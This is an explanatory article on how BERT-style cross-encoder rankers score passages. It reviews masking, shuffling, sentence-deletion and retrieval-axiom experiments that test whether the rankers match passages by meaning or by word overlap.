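# Do BERT-style rankers judge passages by meaning or by surface cues? What experiments and probing show

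## How a BERT ranker scores a passage, and what counts as meaning

Text ranking means ordering texts by how well they meet a request. For every query, a search engine selects a short list from millions of passages and puts the most relevant first. For decades the order depended on counting the words shared by a query and a passage. Since 2019 many search systems have added a second step, in which a neural network takes in the query and a candidate passage together and produces a relevance score. Often that network is BERT, a language model that Google presented in October 2018, or one of its many descendants. Researchers call such a model a ranker, or a re-ranker when it reorders candidates that a faster method has fetched.

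BERT rankers put much better passages at the top than older formulas did. A common explanation is that BERT rankers rank by meaning, while the older formulas could only match words. This is plausible, but nobody can read the reason for a score directly from a model that has more than a hundred million parameters and outputs a single number. Rau and Kamps (2022), in *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, called the gains "not well understood" three years after the first BERT ranker appeared.

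### Counting words with BM25

BM25 dates from 1994 and still fetches the candidates in many systems. In their survey of the field, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, define the score of a passage d for a query q as a sum over the words t that occur in both:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × l / L))

IDF(t) = log((N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5))

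Here tf, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The collection holds N passages, and df of them contain the word, so IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for rare words and low for common ones. The passage has length l, and L is the average length in the collection. The constant k1 sets how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and the constant b, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages.

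With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the expression after k1 equals 1 for a passage of average length, so the factor that multiplies the IDF simplifies to 2.2 × tf / (tf + 1.2).

| Occurrences of the word | Factor, passage of average length | Factor, passage twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.55 |

The second occurrence adds much less than the first, and no amount of repetition lifts the factor above 2.2. Rarity matters more. In a collection of 8.84 million passages, a word that occurs in a thousand of them has an IDF of about 9.1 (with natural logarithms), and a word that occurs in a million has an IDF of about 2.1. Repeating the common word any number of times adds at most about half as much to the score as one occurrence of the rare word in a passage of average length.

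BM25 cannot credit a passage for a query word it lacks. Most software strips word endings first, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", but this does not match different words with similar meanings. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for a tragic love story when Shakespeare wrote of star-crossed lovers. Information retrieval researchers call this problem vocabulary mismatch, and semantic matching should solve it.

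### Reading the query and the passage together

Running BERT over millions of passages for each query would take far too long. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, therefore used BM25 to fetch the top 1,000 passages and had BERT score only those. A re-ranker cannot recover relevant passages that BM25 misses. On MS MARCO, the main public collection, Lin and colleagues report that BM25 in the open-source toolkit Anserini includes about 86% of the relevant passages in its top 1,000. Every passage that BM25 fetches shares at least one word with the query, so ordinary test results cannot show how BERT would treat a passage that shares none.

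For each candidate, the software builds one input:

[CLS] query [SEP] passage [SEP]

The input starts with a special token, [CLS], and a [SEP] token marks the end of each text. BERT's tokenizer splits many words into pieces ("scrolling" becomes "scroll" plus "##ing"), so an exact match inside the model is a match between pieces. The input can be up to 512 tokens long, and Nogueira and Cho truncated queries to 64 tokens. Each token starts as the sum of three vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the query or the passage.

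The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base version of BERT and 24 in the large one. Each layer has 12 or 16 attention heads, which move information between tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) explains how a head computes three further vectors from each token's vector, called the query, the key and the value (this "query" is not the search query). The head multiplies one token's query vector with the key vector of every token in the input, scales the products and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average all the value vectors, and the result is the token's new content. Because the search query and the passage are in the same input, "felines" in the passage can draw on "cats" in the search query, and vice versa, at every layer.

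Nothing in this design determines what a head compares. It could link identical tokens, related words or mere neighbours, and only training settles which.

After BERT's last layer, the ranker uses only the [CLS] token's vector. A single extra layer turns that vector into the probability that the passage is relevant, and the software sorts the candidates by that probability. Any information about the pair that affects the score must therefore reach [CLS] by the end, which makes that token an obvious place for researchers to look.

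A ranker of this type is a cross-encoder. A bi-encoder, or dense retriever, instead encodes the query and the passage separately, each as one vector, and uses the dot product of the two vectors as the score. A search engine can therefore compute all its passage vectors in advance and quickly compare a new query with millions of them. However, query tokens in a bi-encoder cannot attend to passage tokens, so findings about one architecture need separate confirmation in the other.

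The cross-encoder is an old design by AI standards, but it is still widely used. *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (Morand, Vast and colleagues, 2026) says that cross-encoders "remain the standard for second-stage re-ranking" and judges BERT-like models the most viable choice where traffic is heavy. Cross-encoders are also used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a chatbot answers from passages that a search step supplies. *Semantic reranking*, a documentation page from the search-software company Elastic, shows how to rescore the top 100 results, and Roitman cites a large deployment in Walmart's product search. Researchers at the telecoms firm Ericsson use a cross-encoder to re-rank trouble reports (*CREST*, 2025), and another matches claims on social media to the scientific papers behind them (*KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026). Spotify has live-tested a larger, related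 model, built on a generative language model of 0.6 billion parameters, to rank music, podcasts and audiobooks (Petrov, Schüldt and colleagues, *Robust Fusion of Semantic and Behavioural Signals for LLM Reranking in Personalised Search*, 2026).

Large language models can also re-rank passages, but they have not made smaller models redundant. In *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026), a fine-tuned cross-encoder with 109 million parameters beat a prompted model 37 times its size on lists of medical procedures. The cross-encoder can also run on ordinary processors. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) benchmarked 20 re-ranking set-ups and found that older cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO outperformed newer re-rankers, though the paper suggests that its mix of questions may have favoured the older models. Re-ranking does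 not always help. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) found that it improved searches that require reasoning, but that the best bi-encoder-style embedding did better alone on plain semantic retrieval.

### Training data and test sets

Nearly every model in this line of research was trained to rank on MS MARCO, a dataset Microsoft built from anonymised questions asked on Bing. Its passage collection holds 8.8 million extracts from web pages, averaging 56 words each. Human annotators marked the passages that answer a question. The training set has about 503,000 questions and 533,000 such marks, so a typical question has exactly one marked passage.

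A model also needs examples of non-relevant passages, which the labels don't provide. Nogueira and Cho used unmarked passages from BM25's top 1,000 as negatives and trained with the cross-entropy loss, which adds −log(s) for a relevant passage with score s and −log(1 − s) for a non-relevant one. The loss falls as the scores of relevant passages approach 1 and those of the others approach 0. Some of the negatives surely do answer the question, since no annotator looked at them.

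The choice of negatives affects what a ranker learns. Randomly drawn passages (easy negatives) mostly have so little in common with the query that a model could reject them on word overlap alone. Hard negatives, which a retriever picks because they resemble the query, share much of its vocabulary or its topic, so overlap separates them less well and training encourages the model to use other cues. Hard negatives also affect ranking quality. In the 162 training runs of Morand and colleagues, a simple pairwise loss matched a more resource-intensive method that copies a large language model's rankings once it was given the same kind of hard negatives, and it did better on unfamiliar collections. The runs measure only ranking quality, so they don't show which cues the better models use.

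Nogueira and Cho measured their results with MRR@10, the standard measure for MS MARCO. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, BM25 scored 16.7 on the development set, the best earlier neural system 27.8, and BERT-large 36.5.

That measure is coarse because each question has only one positive label. The Deep Learning tracks of TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, provide fuller judgments on the same passages. NIST's assessors graded over 200 passages per query on a four-point scale, for 43 queries in 2019 and 54 in 2020. These grades allow a finer measure, nDCG@10. A passage of grade g at rank i contributes (2^g − 1) / log2(i + 1), and the sum over the top ten is divided by the sum for the best possible order to give a value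 between 0 and 1. Suppose a query has one passage of grade 3 and one of grade 1. Ranking the grade 3 passage first gives 7 + 0.63 = 7.63, the best possible sum. Swapping the two gives 1 + 4.42 = 5.42, so nDCG falls to 5.42 / 7.63 = 0.71. On the 2020 queries, again on a scale to 100, Rau and Kamps measured 49.59 for BM25 and 69.33 for a BERT cross-encoder that reordered BM25's candidates.

Both collections resemble the training data. To test rankers on other material, researchers use BEIR, a benchmark that includes 13 public datasets besides MS MARCO, on subjects such as finance and scientific claims. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) note in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* that BEIR exposed a performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar material, and that the gap is smaller for cross-encoders than for bi-encoders. A scoring strategy that works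 on Bing questions may fail on other text, so a finding from MS MARCO alone deserves some caution.

All these numbers measure agreement with human judgments of relevance. Two assessors judging the same query commonly overlap by only about 60%, according to Lin and colleagues, although the order of competing systems hardly changes with the assessor. A 20-point lead in nDCG is therefore good evidence that one ranker is better than another, but no evidence of how it scores passages.

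### Three claims inside "ranking by meaning"

People who say BERT ranks by meaning may be referring to any of three abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

The most modest claim is that the model matches different words with related meanings. For the query "how long are cats pregnant", the passage "Gestation in felines lasts about nine weeks" contains none of the query's words, so BM25 gives it a score of zero. A ranker with semantic matching would give it a high score. It could do so without understanding sentences, by running a softer version of BM25 that counts "felines" as most of an occurrence of "cats" (a soft term frequency, or soft-TF) and ignores everything else about the passage.

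A stronger claim is that the model uses word order and syntax. "Flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words method cannot tell them apart. To measure how much order matters, Lin and colleagues removed the position vectors from a BERT-large ranker. Its MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell from 0.365 to 0.307, compared with 0.167 for BM25. About seven tenths of BERT's advantage over BM25 therefore remained without any information about order, which is consistent with a model that relies heavily on soft word matching. But these scores are averages over questions of about six words, most of which probably allow only one sensible reading, so they are weak evidence about queries whose meaning depends on word order.

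The third claim, that the model detects whether the passage answers the question, matters most to the person asking. "Cats are pregnant for different lengths of time, so ask your vet" repeats most of the query and stays on the topic but doesn't answer it. MS MARCO's labels mark answers, so training rewards the model for detecting them, but it equally rewards detecting anything that tends to accompany answers, such as a number with a unit or an encyclopaedic tone. BERT's original training also gives some reason for doubt. In a test by Allyson Ettinger that Lin and colleagues recount, BERT had to complete one sentence about what a hammer is and another about what a hammer is not, and its top three guesses were the same for both.

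Surface cues could also explain a score, instead of these abilities. The simplest is word overlap. Repetition is closely related, since a passage that keeps using a query word is more often about that word. Length may also count, because longer passages have more chances to match and a cross-encoder has no explicit length correction like BM25's b. Position could matter if the model favours passages that open with the answer, which is a separate effect from many rankers cutting off the end of long texts. Style could matter too, since fluent prose might score above a clumsy forum post with the same content.

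These cues are all legitimate in themselves. A passage that contains the query's words is usually more likely to be relevant, and a ranker that ignored such cues would perform poorly. The problem arises when an easy signal displaces the intended one, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. Petrov and colleagues at Spotify found an unusually clear example when they added to their model's input a statistic on how often the same search had led people in the same country to the same item. Ranking quality rose by 13.3% with the statistic present, but the model did worse when it was removed. To reduce this dependence, they had to train the model on examples with and without the statistic. They could find the shortcut because the statistic was a separate field that they could delete. Word overlap is harder to isolate because it is spread throughout the text.

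### What an experiment can establish

The simplest way to test whether a ranker treats "felines" as a match for "cats" is to replace one word with the other and check whether the score changes. Other experiments delete the query's words, shuffle the passage, or compare two passages that differ in a single property, which is called a paired-document test. Because the researcher controls the change, a shift in the score is an effect of that change, and the method works even on models whose internals can't be inspected. However, an edit can change more than the researcher intends. An extra word also lengthens the passage and moves the words after it. A shuffled passage is unlike anything in the training data, so a low score may reflect the oddity of the input more than the loss of word order. Even a clean edit shows only how the ranker behaves, and quite different computations could produce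 the same behaviour.

Researchers can look further inside the model by recording its vectors at some layer and training a small classifier or regression, called a probe, to predict a property from them, such as whether the passage contains a synonym of a query word. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the score depends on it. Vast and colleagues decline to use probes because the results are correlational and a powerful probe may perform computation that the ranker never does. There is some experimental support for this concern. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced "amnesic" probing, which erases a property from the vectors and checks whether performance suffers. They found that BERT does not necessarily use the linguistic information that a probe can extract. Attention weights are similarly hard to interpret, because a head may link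 "felines" to "cats" without affecting the final score.

To show that a score depends on particular information inside the model, researchers intervene on the model. Ablation disables a part, such as one attention head, and measures the change in the score. Patching replaces a part's activation with the one it had for another input. If the model is processing a passage about dogs, and inserting one head's output from the passage about felines restores most of the score, that head carries information the score depends on. Such interventions support the finding that one small cross-encoder computes something like BM25 with related words included. Interventions yield the most specific evidence but take the most work. Researchers must usually test components one at a time and weigh each result against what the neighbouring parts do, so the detailed studies tend to cover one model and a narrow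 set of inputs. Vast and colleagues think the field has neglected the question of whether the same heads would do the same job in a larger ranker, or on passages from outside MS MARCO.

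## Hiding and shuffling the words of a passage

A ranker that mainly counts the words a passage shares with the query should still work when only those words are visible, and fail when they are hidden. Rau and Kamps tested both predictions in April 2022 on the 54 queries of the TREC 2020 Deep Learning track. They used the cross-encoder released by Nogueira and Cho to re-rank BM25's top 1,000 passages for each query. In one run, they replaced every passage token that did not occur in the query with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. In the other, they masked only the passage tokens that did occur in the query.

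An invented passage for the query "how long are cats pregnant" shows the two edits, with □ for the mask token and punctuation left alone for readability:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Most cats are pregnant for about 65 days, and a first litter is often small. |
| Only query words visible | □ cats are pregnant □ □ □ □, □ □ □ □ □ □ □. |
| Query words hidden | Most □ □ □ for about 65 days, and a first litter is often small. |

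The results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Ranker and input | nDCG@10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, full passage | 69.33 | 80.85 |
| BM25, full passage | 49.59 | 67.06 |
| Cross-encoder, query words hidden | 49.89 | 65.12 |
| Cross-encoder, only query words visible | 31.70 | 44.38 |

When all the query words were masked in the passages, the cross-encoder still ranked them about as well as BM25 did with those words present. BM25 would have ordered the masked passages at random. When only the query words were visible, the cross-encoder did far worse than BM25. Rau and Kamps concluded that the model underuses exact matches and that its real strength is using context.

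### Whether the ranker underuses exact matches

In the example, one edit hides 12 of the 15 words and the other hides three. MS MARCO passages are much longer on average, so the imbalance there is probably larger. The ranker was not trained on masked passages, and BERT's pretraining selected only about 15% of tokens at a time for possible masking. A passage with a few masks therefore somewhat resembles the model's training text, but one that is mostly masks does not. The fall to 31.70 could mean that the model makes little use of exact matches, or that it uses them in ordinary text but a long row of masks disrupts the computation.

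Unfamiliar input can account for a large part of such a fall. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Models that had also been trained on such damaged inputs were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on them. Across six datasets, this extra training lowered accuracy on intact text by only 0.7 points. Hase and colleagues argue that a normally trained model has learned nothing about inputs with missing words, so its response to them depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Of the five removal methods they compared, using the mask token was among the two mildest. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*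 (2024) found that masking or erasing tokens also often produces unfamiliar inputs for Gemma, a newer language model from Google, and recommends rewriting the text with natural substitutes.

The score of 49.89 has the opposite weakness, because it may overstate how well the model matches by meaning. Pretraining taught BERT to fill in hidden words, and Rau and Kamps acknowledge that the ranker might do so here. The query is part of the same input, so a model that processes "Most □ □ □ for about 65 days" next to "how long are cats pregnant" could restore the missing words and match them exactly. Each mask also marks a place where a query word stood. The experiment cannot show whether the ranker used either clue, so 49.89 is not a clean measure of semantic matching.

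BM25 chose the candidates, so all of them originally shared a word with the query, and much of the text left after masking is probably close to the topic. However, this selection doesn't explain the poor result when only query words are visible. BM25 reached 49.59 on the same candidates, and the masked passages keep all the information it uses except the rarity of each word. The ranker's training may explain the result better, because negatives fetched by BM25 gave the model less reason to rely on word overlap.

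Askari, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller deficit in *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers*. They trained their own BERT-base ranker and repeated the test with only query words visible, using the roughly 7,000 development questions of MS MARCO. The ranker reached an MRR@10 of 0.180, compared with 0.187 for BM25 and 0.342 for the same ranker with full passages. On nDCG@10 it trailed BM25 by 1.6 points, where Rau and Kamps had measured a gap of nearly 18. It scored slightly higher than BM25 on questions that ask for a description. The two experiments differ in model, training and test questions, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the results. Because the deficit nearly vanished in the second test, it is weak support for any general claim that BERT rankers are bad at exact matching.

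Askari and colleagues also ran a better test of that claim, without masks. They inserted BM25's score as a whole number between the query and the passage, and trained the ranker with this input. MRR@10 rose from 0.342 to 0.364, and the three other cross-encoders they tried also improved. The number should not have helped if the plain ranker already made full use of shared words, so the claim that it underuses them has some truth. But the gain is only about two points, and part of it may come from information about word rarity, which a single passage does not reveal.

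One of their queries, "what is the shingles jab", shows the kind of error that adding BM25's score to the input can correct. The plain ranker put a passage about roofing shingles first and a passage about the shingles vaccine 104th, although the vaccine passage contains the word "jab". BM25 had ranked the roofing passage 146th and the vaccine passage 3rd. With BM25's score in the input, the ranker moved the vaccine passage to first place and the roofing passage to 69th. The roofing passage also matches "shingles" exactly, though in the wrong sense, so neglect of exact matches seems a poor description of the original mistake.

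Smaller edits also suggest that exact matches matter in ordinary text. According to *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019), deleting one word from a passage can lower BERT's score from 1 to near 0, and many of the words with this effect are query words or close paraphrases.

### Where the top ten came from

Rau and Kamps also compared how the cross-encoder and BM25 ranked unaltered passages by looking up the BM25 rank of each passage in the cross-encoder's top ten.

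| Place in BM25's ranking | Share of all candidates | Share of the cross-encoder's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1% | 33% |
| 11–100 | 9% | 41% |
| 101–500 | 40% | 19% |
| 501–1,000 | 50% | 6% |

Two thirds of the cross-encoder's top ten came from outside BM25's top ten, so the cross-encoder does much more than adjust BM25's order. Still, BM25's top ten supplied 33 times as many of these passages as a random draw would have. Passages that BM25 ranked high also rarely ended up near the bottom, which Rau and Kamps took as a sign that exact matching is an important part of how the ranker works. That fits badly with their interpretation of the masking test. Neither inference is secure, because relevant passages tend to contain the query's words, and a ranker that didn't use exact matches would still rank many of them high, as BM25 does.

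The promotions include both successes and errors. In the cross-encoder's top ten, 60% of the highly relevant passages and about 75% of the non-relevant ones came from outside BM25's top ten. The cross-encoder also demoted some good passages. Of the highly relevant passages it placed between 11th and 100th, 12% had been high in BM25's ranking. Rau and Kamps write that the model is "dramatically underestimating" some of these passages, but the percentages don't measure how far a passage fell, since a drop from 9th to 12th counts the same as a drop to 99th. Rau and Kamps left the study of individual cases to later work.

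### Removing whole sentences

An earlier experiment avoided masks by deleting complete sentences. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz (2019), in *Cross-Domain Sentence Modeling for Relevance Transfer with BERT*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, ranked newspaper articles, many of which are too long for BERT's input. Her system has BERT-large score each sentence of an article separately, then combines the best one, two or three sentence scores with a score for the whole article:

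article score = α × s_doc + (1 − α) × Σ w_i × s_i

Here s_i is BERT's score for the i-th best sentence, and s_doc comes from BM25 with RM3, a method that expands the query with words from the first results. The weights α and w_i are tuned on some queries and tested on others.

To isolate semantic matching, Akkalyoncu Yilmaz removed every sentence that contained a query word and reran the system on Robust04, a news collection with 250 queries. She measured mean average precision (MAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant articles are ranked nearer the top.

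| System | MAP on Robust04 |
|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.2903 |
| Best BERT system, only sentences without query words | 0.3101 |
| Best BERT system, all sentences | 0.3697 |

BERT's contribution shrank from 0.079 to 0.020, about a quarter of its original size. The remaining improvement was statistically significant, and Lin and colleagues take it as evidence that semantic matches make an important contribution.

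The direction of that result is convincing because the surviving sentences are natural text and none contains a query word. Its size is harder to interpret. The article score s_doc stayed in the formula, so the 0.3101 still includes exact matching from BM25. Tuning could also give unhelpful sentence scores a low weight, which kept the system from falling far below the baseline. Akkalyoncu Yilmaz left for future work the question of how well sentence scores rank articles on their own. The missing three quarters don't measure the value of exact matches either, because the sentences that name the topic often say the most about it, and deleting them also removes that content.

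The gain also depended on the training data. The best system was trained first on MS MARCO and then on tweets, which are about as long as a news sentence. A system trained on MS MARCO alone scored 0.2962 without the query words, which was not significantly better than the baseline. It scored only 0.3028 with all sentences, so its advantage over the baseline was already small.

Semantic matching can find relevant sentences that share no words with the query, but it works poorly when the searcher wants one particular thing. For "international art crime", one of the top-scoring sentences described armed robbers who took Renaissance paintings from a gallery in Zurich, with no word in common with the query. For "flavr savr tomato", the name of a tomato variety, the system favoured words related to tomatoes and did worse than the baseline, which looked for the name itself.

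Lin and colleagues were unsure whether a BERT ranker still needs BM25's score. Adding that score helped in one system but made the results worse when it was added to a BERT ranker's score on MS MARCO. Askari and colleagues also got worse results from a weighted sum of the two scores, but better results when they put BM25's score in the ranker's input. How the scores are combined therefore seems to matter, and a sum with fixed weights cannot adapt to each query and passage.

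### Shuffling the words and removing their positions

Unlike the masking studies, which did not train a ranker on the damaged text, Rau and Kamps trained one on shuffled text in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (July 2022). They fine-tuned BERT-base on MS MARCO with Nogueira and Cho's method, randomly shuffling the tokens of the query and the passage separately. Some tokens are only pieces of words, so shuffling also breaks up some words. In one passage about laundry, the three pieces of "bleach" end up in different places.

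They also trained a ranker without position vectors, so it has no information about word order, although it can still tell query tokens from passage tokens. The table gives nDCG@10 for the TREC 2020 queries and for Robust04, on which none of the rankers had trained.

| Text in training | Text in testing | TREC 2020 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 68.95 | 44.27 |
| Natural | Shuffled | 51.78 | 36.66 |
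| Shuffled | Shuffled | 66.71 | 43.65 |
| Shuffled | Natural | 65.33 | 45.61 |
| No positions | No positions | 66.34 | 46.22 |

On the TREC queries, BM25 scored 47.96. Shuffling the words lowered the ordinary ranker's score by 17.2 points, but a ranker trained on shuffled text scored only 2.2 points below the ordinary ranker on natural text. Sorting the tokens by their ID in BERT's vocabulary gave almost the same pattern. So a ranker can do nearly as well on these queries without word order.

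The ordinary ranker may well still use word order, which was available throughout its training. If so, part of the 17-point loss reflects a real dependence on order and part is a reaction to strange input. In paired-document tests, an ordinary ranker can give a passage a lower score once its words are shuffled, which is consistent with both the 51.78 and the 66.71. The masking test's 31.70 can be compared with the 51.78 because neither model had been trained on the kind of damaged text it was tested on. Training on masked passages might have raised the 31.70 considerably.

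Rau and Kamps also measured sensitivity to word order inside the models by comparing the [CLS] vectors for natural and reordered versions of the same inputs. On a similarity index from 0 to 1, BERT scored 0.44 before any ranking training, the ordinary ranker 0.54, and a ranker trained on reordered text 0.97. Learning to rank made BERT only slightly less sensitive to order. The vectors of the ordinary ranker and the order-free ones were fairly similar in the early layers but very different in the final ones. Two models with nearly equal test scores can evidently work differently inside, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

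The loss from removing positions was not statistically significant, but the TREC test set has only 54 queries, which may be too few to detect a drop of 2.6 points. On this set, the ranker without positions kept 88% of its lead over BM25. In the similar test by Lin and colleagues, which used far more questions, the figure was only about 70%.

### Syntax and word meaning

Rau and Kamps claim that syntax plays no critical role in how well BERT re-ranks. They also conjecture that BERT's advantage comes from richer representations of word meaning and from attention between the query and the passage, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

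The first claim holds for average performance on these two collections, but it is weak evidence about queries whose meaning depends on word order, such as "flights from Oslo to Rome", which are probably too rare to move the average. In their own tests on other language tasks, the average hid losses. Over eight GLUE tasks, BERT scored 78.2 with natural text and 78.1 when trained and tested on sorted tokens. Yet accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.6% on judging whether a sentence answers a question, about 44% more errors, and from 91.6% to 85.6% on classifying the sentiment of a sentence. The average stayed level largely because one task with two possible answers rose from 43.6%, worse than guessing, to 56.3%. Of these tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question is the closest to what searchers want from a ranker, so word order may matter more for finding answers than the ranking scores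 suggest.

All of these rankers also started from a BERT pretrained on text in its natural order, so syntax may have helped shape word vectors that remain useful after shuffling. Pretraining a BERT without word order would test this, but Rau and Kamps considered it too expensive.

Shuffling cannot test the second claim, because a shuffled passage keeps both its exact matches and its related words. But a BERT ranker with no information about word order still beat BM25, which also ignores order, by 18 points, so something other than syntax must explain the lead. Related words are an obvious possible explanation, and the sentence-deletion experiment supports it. The ranker could also be weighting exact matches better than BM25 does, or favoring words that often occur in answers, and shuffling would not affect either. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary one factor while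 holding the others fixed.

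## Comparing pairs of passages that differ in one property

A paired-document test compares two passages that are meant to differ in only one property, whereas masking or shuffling passages alters many properties at once. Running the test on thousands of pairs shows which kind of passage a ranker usually favours. Early tests of this kind on BERT took their properties from retrieval axioms, which are rules that predate neural rankers.

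### Rules that a ranking function should obey

A retrieval axiom states a condition under which one passage should score higher than another. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) dates the idea to 1994 and recounts that adding axioms to the training of neural rankers made them learn faster and generalise better. So there was some reason to expect a good ranker to follow the axioms.

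*Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (Câmara and Hauff, 2022; first presented in 2020) tested nine axioms on BERT. The table states four of them for a one-word query q. Here c(w, D) is the number of times word w occurs in passage D, L(D) is the passage's length, S(D) is its score, and sim measures how close two words are in meaning.

| Axiom | Condition | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1, more query words | L(D1) = L(D2) and c(q, D1) > c(q, D2) | S(D1) > S(D2) |
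| TFC2, diminishing returns | D1, D2 and D3 are equally long, c(q, D1) > 0, and the count of q rises by one from D1 to D2 and by one from D2 to D3 | S(D2) − S(D1) > S(D3) − S(D2) |
| LNC1, length penalty | c(q, D1) = c(q, D2), and D2 has one more occurrence of some other word | S(D1) ≥ S(D2) |
| STMC1, semantic similarity | D1 and D2 are single words d1 and d2, neither of them q, and sim(q, d1) > sim(q, d2) | S(D1) > S(D2) |

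BM25 normally satisfies the first three constraints. It fails STMC1 because it gives both single-word passages a score of zero. It also fails TFC1 when a word occurs in more than half the collection, because the IDF is then negative and each repetition lowers the score.

Anyone can work out from BM25's formula whether it satisfies a retrieval axiom, but a ranker with millions of parameters has to be tested on examples. In 2019, Daniël Rennings and colleagues introduced diagnostic datasets for this purpose. For each axiom, they collected real documents that met its condition, then counted how often a ranker put them in the required order. They tested neural models older than BERT on four axioms.

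### How BERT scored on the axioms

Real documents almost never meet the original conditions, so Câmara and Hauff relaxed them. For TFC1, they allowed queries of several words and pairs of documents that differed in length by up to ten words. One document had to contain each query word at least as often as the other, and more query words in total. For STMC1, they gave every word a fixed vector, averaged the vectors of the non-query words in a document, and measured how close this average was to the average for the query.

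They looked for suitable pairs among the top 100 documents that query likelihood returned for each query. Query likelihood is a classical word-counting model that scores a document by the probability of producing the query by drawing words at random from that document. Their ranker was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. They trained it on web documents from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, and its input was limited to the first 512 tokens of each document.

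The last two columns show how often each model put the documents in the order the axiom requires. The third column shows how often that order agreed with human labels, counting only pairs where one document had a relevance label.

| Axiom | Pairs (triples for TFC2) | Agreement with labels | Query likelihood | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1, more query words | 119,690 | 91% | 99% | 61% |
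| TFC2, diminishing returns | 10,682 | 29% | 70% | 39% |
| M-TDC, rarer query words count more | 13,871 | 82% | 88% | 51% |
| LNC1, length penalty | 14.5 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LNC2, repeating the whole document does not lower its score | 7,452 | – | 100% | 0% |
| TP, query words close together | 3.0 million | 18% | 39% | 41% |
| STMC1, semantic similarity | 319,579 | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| STMC2, an exact match counts at least as much as related words | 7.3 million | 63% | 70% | 51% |
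| STMC3, words related to further query words | 217,104 | 35% | 70% | 51% |

Guessing would give about 50%, and DistilBERT was close to that on most axioms. Yet it ranked passages much better than query likelihood did, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263. Câmara and Hauff concluded that BERT had learned nothing related to the axioms and that the field needed different ones.

A model can break these rules and still rank well, partly because the rules are often poor guides to relevance in this collection. In pairs with one relevant document, that document had the query words closer together only 18% of the time. Training on relevance labels doesn't reward a ranker for following such a rule. TFC1 agrees with the labels, but only 1,416 of its 119,690 pairs contain a labelled document. The other 99% compare two unlabelled documents, and their order relative to each other doesn't affect nDCG.

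The pairs also differ in more than the property under test. Two documents of similar length that mention "cats" three times and five times will differ in most of their other words too. Query likelihood uses only the counts of the query words and the length, so the condition accounts for nearly everything that affects its score, but BERT's score also depends on the rest of the text. Word counts could therefore have a substantial effect even when agreement is 61%, because other differences could often outweigh that effect.

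The LNC1 row suggests that at least one dataset did not test its axiom. Query likelihood's formula always gives a lower score to the longer of two documents with the same query-word counts, so it should have reached 100%, but it reached only 50%. The condition requires the "longer" document to have one extra occurrence of one non-query word but doesn't restrict the other non-query words, so in natural text that document was probably often the shorter one.

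Some of the rules are themselves debatable. To test LNC2, Câmara and Hauff appended copies of a document to the original, and DistilBERT nearly always scored the longer version lower. They point out that this behaviour is defensible because the copies add no new information. DistilBERT's training data also contained no such repetition.

The 50% on STMC1 is the most surprising figure, since semantic matching is supposed to be BERT's strength. Câmara and Hauff suspect that the cause is their measure of similarity, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Their ranking results support this. They divided the test queries into three groups by the share of query words that occurred in the relevant document. DistilBERT beat query likelihood in all three, and clearly in the group with the least overlap. An average of fixed word vectors over a whole document is a crude summary of its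 meaning, so we can learn little about BERT from the failure on STMC1.

### Testing the axioms in combination

Ranking functions combine several rules. BM25 balances repetition against length and rarity, so a passage can be better by one axiom and worse by another. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined 20 axioms. For every pair of documents, each axiom yields 1 if it favours the first document, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it doesn't apply. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learned to predict from these 20 numbers which document a given ranker had placed higher. The share of correct predictions on unseen pairs shows how much of the ranking the axioms can account for.

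The share was between 54% and 61% for two BERT rankers on MS MARCO documents, depending on how Völske and colleagues grouped the pairs. One of the rankers used Akkalyoncu Yilmaz's sentence-scoring method. Guessing gives 50%, so even combined, the axioms did little better than chance. BM25's share was only slightly higher, at 60% to 64%, although the axioms describe formulas of its kind. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from how the axioms were put into practice.

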